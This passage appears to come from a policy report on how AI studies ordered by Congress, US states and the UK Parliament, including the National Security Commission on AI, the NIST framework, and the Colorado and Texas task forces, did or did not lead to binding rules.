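President Trump signed the law that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence on 13 August 2018. The commission had six months to report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018). It did not start work until 2019 and delivered its first report that July. The final report followed on 1 March 2021, after a unanimous vote (Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021)).

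Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the Defense and Commerce Departments chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Congress had asked the commission to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security, as well as the risks of military use and the ethical questions.

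The commission mainly argued that the government was adopting AI too slowly. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* called for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists proposals to create a Digital Corps of temporary technical staff, set up an accredited academy to train government technologists, and automate many intelligence tasks by 2030.

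The usual measure of the commission's success is that Congress put 19 of its recommendations into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. That figure comes from the commission itself. Its former spokesperson gave it to an AI newsletter for The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), and Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, reported the commission's claim of "over 19". A recommendation may count as adopted even if Congress took only part of it. The reported examples fall into three groups:

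| Kind of measure | Examples | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center reports directly to the deputy secretary of defence | Defense Department |
| Staff | Test recruits' computational thinking; train personnel departments to develop AI talent; bring in technology workers through an exchange programme | Defense Department |
| Money | Fund AI research outside defence | Federal research agencies |

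None of these examples puts a duty on a company that develops AI, and some of the text was optional even for the government. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*, one section permits but does not require the secretary of defence to set up the steering committee on emerging technology that the commission had proposed.

Congress enacted these measures on 1 January 2021, two months before the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its *Final Report* (2021). The measures came from interim reports and memoranda, which the commission had issued steadily because it thought a single report at the end would be too late. The *Final Report* also supplied draft statutes and executive orders. OTA's critics had complained that its reports arrived after Congress had decided. The commission largely avoided this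 problem by fitting its advice to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year.

The commission also had well-placed supporters. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik had led the effort to create it, and by 2021 they were the chairman and senior Republican of the House subcommittee that handled military technology. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that they planned to put more of the commission's recommendations into the next defence bill. The studies of the 1970s seldom had sponsors who could write the advice into a bill.

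That next act, for fiscal year 2022, required the secretary of defence to report annually for two years on every recommendation that concerned the department (ETO AGORA, *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). The secretary had to state whether the department would carry out each one, with a timetable if so and a justification if not. The reports went to the defence committees and did not have to cover recommendations to other agencies.

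The commission did propose some limits on the government's use of AI. It wanted agencies to assess the risks of their AI systems and an independent auditor to review those systems. For legal restrictions, it mainly proposed a task force to study the question and make recommendations. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) objected that the commission gave Congress no substantive limits on AI to enact.

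Critics attributed the commission's advice to its membership. In Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted" because companies whose executives sat on it competed for Pentagon contracts. Ylli Bajraktari, its executive director, replied that most members were not from the technology industry and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. The conflict of interest was real, but Congress's instructions may explain the advice just as well, since a commission told to advance AI for national security was always likely to recommend more spending and faster adoption.

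One recommendation did concern binding rules on companies: the commission wanted the United States and its allies to restrict sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of both chipmaking equipment and advanced AI chips. The department relied on existing powers that it had already used against Huawei, so the commission was at most one influence among several. These rules control what companies sell abroad rather than how they build AI.

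*National Security Commission on AI: ordered August 2018; final report March 2021; study-only, with a response duty for the Pentagon added in December 2021; statute January 2021 with duties on federal bodies only, 2.4 years from order and before the final report, traced; chip export rules October 2022, 4.2 years from order, 1.6 from delivery, followed.*

### Computing resources, jobs and a voluntary framework

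The same defence act contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a federal programme of AI research. Among other work, it ordered a task force to plan a national research resource of shared computers and data for researchers who could not afford their own. The commission had proposed both the resource and the task force.

In January 2023 the National AI Research Resource Task Force recommended creating the resource, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot with computing time and other help from companies and other agencies. Congress still had to authorise the permanent version. A bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, had support from both parties but had not passed by the end of 2024. The task force proposed spending, so even full adoption would not have produced a binding rule.

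*Research resource: ordered January 2021; delivered January 2023; study-only; none by December 2026.*

The Act also ordered a National Academies study of how AI would affect workers, due in two years. The Academies published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in November 2024, almost two years late. The panel expected AI to raise productivity but thought its effects on jobs and wages were uncertain, and it asked for better data and more research. The delay gave the panel time to consider ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only weeks before the original deadline.

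*Workforce: ordered January 2021; delivered November 2024; study-only; none by December 2026.*

The most influential product of the Act was the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, two years to write it, and NIST published it on 26 January 2023, less than a month late. The framework sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions:

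- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and under what policies.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for and whom it might harm.
- **Measure:** test and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

Companies can use all, part or none of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Turner Lee and Malamud (2024), in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*, describe it as perhaps one of the most widely mentioned tools for building more ethical AI, and note that NIST has no power to make or enforce rules. The lack of a federal rule is consistent with the statute, in which Congress asked for a voluntary framework. Some state laws now refer to the framework.

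*Risk framework: ordered January 2021; delivered January 2023; order for a voluntary framework; no federal rule by December 2026, as Congress had specified.*

### Deepfakes and harmful content

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video made or altered with AI. In the defence act of December 2019, Congress gave the director of national intelligence 180 days to report on how foreign governments might use deepfakes. It also ordered the director to notify Congress of foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections, and authorised a prize for detection technology. A year later, it ordered the Department of Homeland Security to report annually for five years on deepfake technology and ways to detect it. In the same period, Congress also ordered research on detection and a military study of deepfakes of service members.

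The intelligence report was for the intelligence committees, and its delivery has not been publicly confirmed. The first report from Homeland Security appears to date from early 2023, about a year late. Both orders required information about foreign threats and detection, and neither required a draft rule.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes made with AI. Websites and apps must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The campaign for the law relied on the experiences of victims, including teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The earlier studies were mostly about disinformation and had little to do with the law.

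*Deepfakes: ordered December 2019 to January 2021; first report from Homeland Security apparently early 2023; study-only, one repeated annually; statute on intimate images May 2025; 5.4 years from the first order, about 2.3 from delivery; followed.*

In December 2020 Congress also asked the FTC how AI could help find and remove harmful material online. The harms Congress listed included fraud, fake reviews, deepfakes, harassment, child sexual abuse material and illegal drug sales. The FTC published its report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, in June 2022 after a 4–1 vote.

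The FTC warned Congress against relying on AI to detect harmful online content. Detection tools made many mistakes because they often could not judge context or keep up with people trying to evade them. They could also treat some groups of speakers unfairly, and companies might collect more personal data to improve them. The FTC advised against laws requiring companies to use the tools and suggested that Congress begin with laws making companies more open about the ones they already used.

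Congress followed the report's advice not to require companies to use AI against the harms on the list, but it has not passed the general law on the transparency of detection tools that the report recommended. The warning was sound for the systems of 2022, but detection has improved since. Congress asked for only one report, so, as with the encryption study of 2000, nobody is required to update its findings.

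*AI against online harms: ordered December 2020; delivered June 2022; study-only; none by December 2026, partly on the study's advice.*

### The government's own use of AI

The AI in Government Act, part of the spending law of 27 December 2020, ordered guidance rather than a study. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, had 270 days to tell agencies how to acquire and use AI. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following the guidance.

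OMB issued its government-wide guidance on AI two and a half years after the September 2021 deadline. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the guidance was still missing in December 2023 and that agencies could not manage AI consistently without it. Agencies also could not write their own plans until it was issued, so the delay held up work across the government. A late plan had delayed the small-drone rule in the same way.

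OMB issued the guidance on 28 March 2024, as President Biden's executive order on AI required. Agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to AI systems that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OMB replaced the guidance on 3 April. The new version put more weight on adopting AI quickly, but still required a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for uses classified as high-impact.

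The 2024 guidance therefore lasted about a year, but the statute behind it remains in force. The statute requires OMB to update its guidance every two years until 2037, with the next update due by April 2027, but leaves the content to each president.

These memoranda bind federal agencies and can affect, through contract terms, companies that sell AI to them. They do not apply to AI that a company sells to anyone else.

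*Government use of AI: ordered December 2020; direct order for guidance, due September 2021; issued March 2024, replaced April 2025; no binding rule by December 2026; 3.3 years from order to the first guidance.*

### How many requirements agencies carried out

Offices other than OMB also fell behind. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, published in December 2022 by Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, covers the AI in Government Act and two of President Trump's executive orders, one from 2019 on American leadership in AI and one from 2020 on trustworthy AI in government. The researchers looked for public evidence that officials had met each requirement in the act and the two orders, and could verify fewer than 40% of them.

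The 2019 order and later OMB guidance required agencies to publish plans identifying their legal authority to regulate AI in the private sector. The researchers found no such plan from 88% of the agencies they examined. Congress had not ordered these plans, but they would have shown which agencies could act on a study's findings without a new statute. The study of vehicle electronics had led to no rule partly because NHTSA was unsure of its powers.

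The method probably understates what agencies did, because it counts completed but unpublished work as unverified. However, many of the requirements were to publish something, and for those the absence of a public document is good evidence of failure. The method also gives minor administrative tasks the same weight as major policies.

In a 2023 audit, GAO found about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in agencies' inventories, though some inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For that report, GAO reviewed five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda, and found 94 requirements then in force that covered the whole government or affected all of it. Examples include listing the uses of AI each year and setting up a training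 programme for staff who buy it.

| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2022 | Requirements in one statute and two executive orders | Public evidence of completion for fewer than 40% |
| GAO's audit recommendations, 2023 | 35 recommendations on meeting AI requirements | Four carried out by July 2025 |
| GAO's inventory, 2025 | Requirements still current in July 2025 | 94, with no check on compliance |

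These results cannot be combined to show a trend. GAO left out requirements that agencies had already finished or that presidents had revoked, including the more than 100 in Biden's order, and it did not test whether agencies were meeting the 94. Its inventory also covers only duties on agencies, not on private companies. OMB declined to meet with GAO's staff and did not comment on the draft. No newer study appears to have repeated the Stanford check across the government.

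### Preparation for law, or a substitute for it

Supporters of the studies argue that they contributed to later laws even where no rule followed. This is clearly true of the national security commission, at least for laws about the government. In 2021 Congress created a similar commission on biotechnology, and a researcher quoted by CNAS (2021), a think tank on security policy, said the new commission's duties mirrored those of the AI commission. The 2020 Act also gave Congress a definition of AI that it could reuse, and the NIST framework gave agencies and companies a shared vocabulary.

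The opposing view is that studies and voluntary documents took the place of rules. Turner Lee and Malamud warned in January 2024 that, without action by Congress, federal AI policy would be easy to reverse. They were soon proved right when Biden's order was revoked after 15 months. The order had required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government, the closest the country had come to a federal duty on AI developers.

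The studies could hardly have replaced rules between 2018 and 2020, because Congress was unlikely to pass any even without the studies. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which would have made large companies assess their automated decision systems for bias and other harms, had little support and never reached a vote in committee.

The argument is stronger for the years after ChatGPT's release. Members introduced many more bills, and opponents could by then point to an existing voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that much of the legislation proposed since 2023 emphasised voluntary guidelines and best practices. NIST's work may have encouraged that approach, though reluctance to regulate could explain both.

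By then, the obstacle to AI legislation was disagreement rather than a lack of information. Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held nine forums with experts and companies in 2023 and published a plan for legislation with colleagues from both parties in May 2024. A House task force was also preparing a report. In December 2024, however, Axios reported that Senate Republicans had abandoned the AI package after the election. Senator Ted Cruz objected that several of the bills, including one to authorise NIST's AI Safety Institute, extended the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Another study would not have settled that disagreement. Members of both parties had nonetheless proposed a national commission in 2023 to recommend how to regulate AI. Turner Lee and Malamud thought it a good place to start, although they also wrote that policymakers had "already gathered a wealth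 of information".

By May 2025, Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of the hundreds of AI bills introduced since 2017, and nearly half of those enacted were parts of spending or defence acts, according to the Congressional Research Service. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through the annual defence bill. The act for fiscal year 2026 has 37 sections related to AI, according to ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI laws.

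Two of those sections bind private parties. One gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems, and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. The other lets the Treasury prohibit Americans from making certain investments in foreign AI and other sensitive technologies, and orders it to write the regulations. Congress did not make either restriction wait for a study. Its members already agreed about the threat from China, and the Treasury had been running a similar investment programme under an executive order since January 2025.

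## AI studies ordered by state legislatures and the UK Parliament

Several state legislatures have passed general laws on how private companies develop or use AI, which Congress has not done. Texas, Colorado, Vermont and Illinois also ordered studies of AI between 2018 and 2024, and the UK Parliament ordered one in 2025. The states legislated faster than Congress, but mostly for reasons other than their studies.

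### Texas

In June 2023 the Texas legislature told state agencies to list the automated systems they used, and created a temporary AI Advisory Council to study the lists. The study covered AI use by government but not by business. According to Texas 2036, a policy research group, the council had until December 2024 to report on how the state's use of AI affected citizens. It also had to recommend ways to protect privacy, prevent discrimination and give agencies an ethical framework.

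The AI law that Governor Abbott signed on 22 June 2025 covers both. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) dates the bill to 14 March, 100 days before the signing. The law was much weaker than the earlier version, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, which its sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, circulated the previous autumn.

| Subject | First draft | Enacted law |
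|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Duties on anyone who develops or uses a "high-risk" system | Bans on a few uses, such as deliberately encouraging suicide or crime |
| Discrimination | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination | Ban on intentional discrimination; unequal results alone do not prove intent |
| Documentation | Developers must give business customers a written report on how to use and monitor the system | No routine report; the attorney general can demand information after a complaint |

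The enacted law covers some of the council's subjects. It bars government agencies from scoring citizens on their social behaviour and limits the agencies' use of biometric identification. The ethical framework is in a separate law from the same month, Senate Bill 1964, which orders a code of ethics for state and local government. It is closer to the council's task, but it does not regulate private companies' own use of AI.

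The council probably influenced the sponsor, Capriglione, since he sat on it. But the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), which gives the official case for the main law, starts from the views of a House select committee on AI. That committee was a group of legislators holding hearings, not a mandated study. A study of agencies' software also can't explain why lawmakers scaled back the duties on businesses, which they did after heavy criticism from companies and free-market groups.

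The law also set up another advisory body, the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, to find problems, identify laws that impede innovation and suggest changes for the legislature to make (Texas Legislature, *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*). The council cannot issue binding rules.

*Texas: ordered June 2023; due December 2024; study-only; statute June 2025; 2.0 years from order, about 0.5 from the due date; followed.*

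### Colorado

Colorado passed its AI law before studying it. The 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 with evident reluctance. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges* describes his signing statement, in which he asked legislators to refine the main definitions and revisit the compliance rules before the law's February 2026 effective date.

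Weeks later the legislature replaced a task force on facial recognition with one on AI, and told it to propose protections for consumers and workers. Its 26 members met six times. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* describes how they split into an industry group and a public interest group that agreed on little. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by level of agreement and mostly recommended further discussion. Readers can compare this list with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the law that replaced the 2024 act, to see what became of each dispute.

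| Issue | Task force, February 2025 | Law of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "consequential" | Agreement likely with more time | Narrower, with a long list of exceptions |
| When companies must assess a system's impact | Agreement likely with more time | No assessments |
| Definition of algorithmic discrimination | Depended on a wider compromise | Removed; existing discrimination law applies |
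| Duty of care | Firm disagreement | Removed |
| Time to correct a violation before enforcement | Firm disagreement | 60 days where correction is possible, until 2030 |
| Consumer's right to appeal | Firm disagreement | Human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The remaining law mostly requires disclosure. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language.

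That law came 15 months after the report. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) recounts how attempts to amend the 2024 act stalled in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Polis called that August. Shortly before the special session ended, the Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, proposed only moving the start date to 30 June 2026. In October Polis assembled his own working group, which met in private and agreed unanimously on a new framework in March 2026, according to Clark Hill's *CO Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial CO AI Act* (2026). Little disagreement remained by then. Senators introduced the bill on 1 May, it passed by votes of 34–1 and 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

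The task force did not recommend delaying the law or removing its duty of care, and reported only that its members disagreed on both. The governor had asked for changes before the task force existed. The task force's effect was probably indirect. By ordering a review before anyone had to obey the law, the legislature signaled to companies that the text was still negotiable, and the review then produced a public list of their objections. A group that the legislature had not commissioned reached the decisive agreement.

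The new law is not yet settled either. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The October draft kept the January date, and officials offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In May, Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still postpone the start.

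*Colorado: ordered June 2024; delivered February 2025; study-only; statute May 2026, loosening an earlier law; 1.9 years from order, 1.3 from delivery; followed.*

### State laws and the federal risk framework

Both states also gave a legal role to the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary document that Congress ordered from NIST in 2021, but neither required companies to adopt it.

Colorado's 2024 act required companies using high-risk AI to run a risk management programme, and named the framework as one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that found and corrected a violation, for example through its own testing, also had a defence if it otherwise complied with the framework or an equivalent. The act came close to making the framework compulsory, because following it was the safest way to meet a duty that companies could not avoid.

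The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* has a similar defence. A company can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework. The defence matters less in Texas because most of the bans require intent, so a company that merely failed to manage its risks has seldom broken the law. Senate Bill 1964 gives NIST's framework a firmer role in government by requiring the code of ethics to align with it.

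The 2026 Colorado law does not mention the framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists "None" under governance for the new law, where the old one had impact assessments and risk management programmes. Without a compulsory programme, there was nothing to measure against the framework. The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so the old duties appear to have applied on paper since 30 June 2026, but the attorney general had little reason to enforce rules that would soon be repealed.

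Voluntary standards generally do not bind anyone, but a state can give one some legal force by referring to it in a law. Colorado and Texas both referred to the latest version of NIST's document, so NIST could change what counted as a defence in those states by revising it, for as long as the state laws remained in force.

### Vermont and Illinois

Vermont's study came much earlier. A 2018 law created a task force on AI, which reported in January 2020. It recommended a permanent commission and a code of ethics, but no specific regulation of AI. A May 2022 statute created an AI division and an advisory council, and required the division to propose a code of ethics and keep an inventory of the state government's AI systems. Of the studies in this group, Vermont's most clearly matches a later statute, which imposed no costs on private companies.

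*Vermont: ordered May 2018; delivered January 2020; study-only; statute May 2022 with duties on state bodies only; 4.0 years from order, 2.4 from delivery; traced.*

In August 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, Illinois ordered a task force to study generative AI. The task force had to consider consumer protection, schools, public services, civil rights, jobs and cybersecurity, and it reported in December 2024. The report cannot have caused the state's ban on employers using AI in ways that discriminate, because that law was signed in August 2024.

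In July 2026 Illinois went further than any other state by requiring the largest AI developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law most resembles those that California and New York passed in 2025, and Illinois much more likely borrowed from them than acted on its task force's report. The legislature had asked the task force about people using chatbots and similar tools at work, at school and in public offices, while the 2026 law covers companies building the most powerful models and the severe harms those models might cause.

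*Illinois: ordered August 2023; delivered December 2024; study-only; frontier developer statute July 2026; 2.9 years from order, 1.6 from delivery; followed.*

### California's report, ordered by the governor

A California study was more closely connected to a law, but it does not count here because the legislature did not order it. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill for the most powerful AI models and asked a group of academics to advise on a better approach. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed a law containing versions of all three in September 2025, 104 days after the report.

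Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, introduced its successor in January 2025, before the academics had finished their report, so the report changed a bill already under way. It was still in an unusually strong position because the governor who had vetoed the earlier bill had chosen the academics, and he would find it awkward to veto a bill that followed their advice. A legislature's own task force seldom has that influence over the governor, but Colorado's working group, whose members the governor also chose, did have it.

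### The UK report on copyright and AI

Parliament ordered the British study in place of a rule that the House of Lords had wanted. Companies train AI models on vast numbers of books, pictures and recordings, many of them under copyright. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation with four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in every case, allow training on copyright works in general, or allow it unless the owner opted out. It preferred the last. While the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament, members of the House of Lords tried to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, calls the government's duty to report part of the compromise that ended the dispute.

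Section 136 of the Act, in the UK Parliament's *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, gave ministers nine months to publish a report covering all four options and any suitable alternatives. The Act passed on 19 June 2025, and they published the report on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 11,520 responses to the consultation, most of them from copyright owners and the creative industries. Many repeated template letters, so the number is a poor measure of public opinion. Most respondents rejected the opt-out, and some AI developers disliked it too, because other countries were more permissive. The government dropped it as its preferred option without choosing another. It called the evidence on how copyright affects AI development "limited and uncertain" and said it would not change copyright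 law until it was confident that reform would work. It did propose to end the copyright protection that works made entirely by computer have had since 1988.

Little has followed. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asks for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August that it was still considering whether such a duty would be workable. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister to ask which department was now responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would open a consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces, which it had planned for the summer.

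The study helped creators by preventing a weakening of their rights, because the consultation it reported on ended the government's support for the change. But keeping the old law gives them only limited help. Their rights cover copying in Britain, while most training happens abroad, and without disclosure they can hardly tell whether a company has used their work.

*Copyright and AI: ordered June 2025; delivered March 2026; study-only; none by December 2026.*

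### Why the timing differs

All four states passed a law within about four years of ordering their studies, three of them within three years. These states are not a fair sample, because Texas, Colorado and Illinois attract attention for the laws they passed, while AI task forces in many other states led to little.

Short sessions are part of the explanation. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, so a report due in December 2024 arrived just before the session, and a failed bill would probably have waited until 2027. In Colorado, AI Law Wiki's *Colorado AI Act Working Group Revision 2026* (2026) described the rewrite as a race against adjournment on 13 May. But the adjournment deadline also contributed to the failure of the 2025 amendments. Deadlines seem to speed up agreement when negotiators are already close, and to end the discussion when they are not.

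Single-party control explains only part of the difference between these states and Congress. Republicans controlled Texas, and Democrats controlled Colorado and Illinois, but Colorado's long dispute was largely between a Democratic governor and Democratic legislators. Congress passed no general law on AI companies in 2021 and 2022, or after January 2025, although one party held the presidency and both chambers in each period. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to proceed, which usually requires support from the other party. Few state bills face a threshold that high.

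Having fewer veto points did not make Britain the fastest to legislate. A government with a majority in the Commons can pass almost any bill it wants, and the Lords can only delay it. That majority also lets ministers ignore a study they did not ask for. The Lords could make the government write a report but not legislate, and a government unsure of its policy has no reason to hurry.

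## What larger samples of commissions, reports and deadlines show

The cases described so far probably include too many successes, but other researchers have collected larger samples of commissions, audit recommendations and deadlines. None of these samples shows how often a study of a new technology led to a binding rule, but each covers part of the process.

### Advisory commissions

The US government has set up more than 200 commissions since 1983, according to FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025). Jordan Tama, a political scientist, collected data on those that dealt with national security. His *Terrorism and National Security Reform* defines a commission as a temporary advisory panel with at least one private citizen as a member and no more than four years to report. He left out panels of the National Research Council, and the definition also excludes studies that agencies do themselves.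 His sample therefore omits most of the kinds of study covered in the earlier sections.

In *What Makes Commissions Successful*, Tama and Kirchhoff (2019) summarised for the newly formed National Security Commission on AI what had happened to all 55 national security commissions created between 1981 and 2009. Tama had identified the recommendations that each report emphasised most and checked whether the government adopted them within two years.

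| Commissions | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up after a disaster or scandal | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Set up without one | 31% | 17% | 52% |

The AI commission belonged to the second group, so the memo advised it to expect some government action on about half of its recommendations.

The rate of binding rules would be much lower than these rates, because an adopted recommendation often only reorganizes the government. For example, a commission on the failed intelligence about Iraqi weapons led to a national security branch in the FBI and a similar division in the Justice Department.

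Tama's statistical tests covered the 51 commissions that had reported by 2006. Commissions had more influence if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress created them, or if they had a narrow mandate. Tama explained in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011) that Congress takes longer than the executive branch to set up a panel and appoint its members, so the pressure for reform may have passed by the time the panel reports. Congress had nevertheless created 29 of the 45 national security panels since 1993.

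Another possible explanation for the effect of a crisis is that the same disaster may produce both the commission and the reform. Tama tried to separate the two explanations by interviewing officials. Several told him that the FBI and Justice Department changes would not have happened without the commission's report, which the FBI's director had resisted. This is good evidence about one commission but weaker evidence about the other 50.

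The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by the same defence act as the AI commission, is an exception to all three patterns. It came from Congress, had a broad subject and did not follow a particular crisis, yet the government fully or partly carried out 58% of its 82 recommendations within two years. Its staff had turned 54 of them into draft legislation, and four of its members sat in Congress. FDD has an interest in a good score because it houses the commission's successor body, but the 22 commission provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2021 are easy to check.

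Results differ in other samples. Thomas Wolanin, whose 1975 book Tama summarises, found that the government acted on an important recommendation from about half of 99 commissions. This test is easier, since a commission needed only one such recommendation to pass. Amy Zegart found that the government had not carried out the vast majority of proposals from intelligence commissions in the decade before September 2001.

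### GAO's recommendations

GAO reports much better results. It normally checks its recommendations after four years, and by then agencies have usually carried out about three-quarters of them. By January 2026, agencies had carried out 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, according to Legis1 (2026). Congress has also dealt with most of the recommendations GAO addresses to it. Of more than 1,150 since 2000, nearly a quarter were unresolved in April 2026, according to FEDmanager's *GAO* (2026), though GAO sometimes closes a recommendation that nobody has adopted.

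The rate is high partly because GAO staff return to open recommendations year after year and publish the results, whereas most commissions disband. GAO also shows agencies its drafts before publication, so both sides have a chance to agree on something practical. Most importantly, its recommendations are usually narrow and go to an official who already has the power to carry them out. A typical one concerns how NASA reports the costs of its moon programme. GAO itself decides whether the agency has done enough, and it allows four years, compared with Tama's two.

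A study of a new technology seldom has these advantages. Its main recommendation may require a new statute, and often nobody is assigned to follow up on it. Even GAO's recommendations on AI have fared worse so far. Applying the 77% rate to AI commissions or one-off reports would therefore give a forecast that is much too high.

### Missed deadlines

Legal scholars had long studied how Congress controls agencies through money, appointments and procedures, but had largely neglected its control over timing, as *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) pointed out. The most quoted count of missed deadlines came later, from Scott Atherley of the R Street Institute, a think tank. Using rulemaking data collected by the Office of Management and Budget, he reported that agencies missed more than 1,400 rulemaking deadlines between 1995 and 2014 and met fewer than half. Mastrodimos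 (2023) cited the same total in the Stanford Law Review, nine years after the data ended.

Atherley blamed missed deadlines on unrealistic dates and the lack of any penalty. Congress is often the only party that a missed deadline harms, and in practice it cannot sue the agency. According to R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015), agencies met almost 80% of court-set deadlines. Agencies often help negotiate those dates, which must explain part of the difference.

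People harmed by the delay can sue, but the result depends on the court. Sylvester (2024) explains that some federal courts automatically order an agency to act when it has missed a statutory deadline, while others weigh the missed deadline as one of several factors. A linked rule is therefore most useful to people who can afford a lawsuit and live where courts issue these orders automatically.

Atherley's figures cover rules. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of late studies.

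### The Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis, ordered dozens of studies and hundreds of rules. It allows a larger comparison of mandated studies with mandated rules than any other recent law, though it is not about technology.

Even counting the rules is difficult, and the law firm Davis Polk called it "more of an art than a science". Copeland (2010), in *Rulemaking Requirements and Authorities in the Dodd-Frank Act*, found more than 300 provisions that required or permitted a rule, most of which appeared to let the agency decide whether to issue one. Davis Polk counted only mandatory rules, but counted a rule once for each regulator that had to issue it.

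| Who counted | Date | Required rules finished |
|---|---|---|
| Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) | July 2013 | 158 of 398 (40%) |
| GAO | December 2016 | About 75% of the 236 provisions it monitored |
| Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank’s Seventh Anniversary* (2017) | July 2017 | 280 of 390 (72%) |
| SEC's *Implementing the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* | February 2026 | 81 of 86 of its own provisions, four of them only in part |

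Agencies eventually issued most of the Dodd-Frank rules, but late. By July 2013, 279 deadlines had passed, and agencies had finished the required work for only 107 of them, whether on time or late. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) explains that Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only while the work was unfinished, so a rule issued two years late no longer counted as missed.

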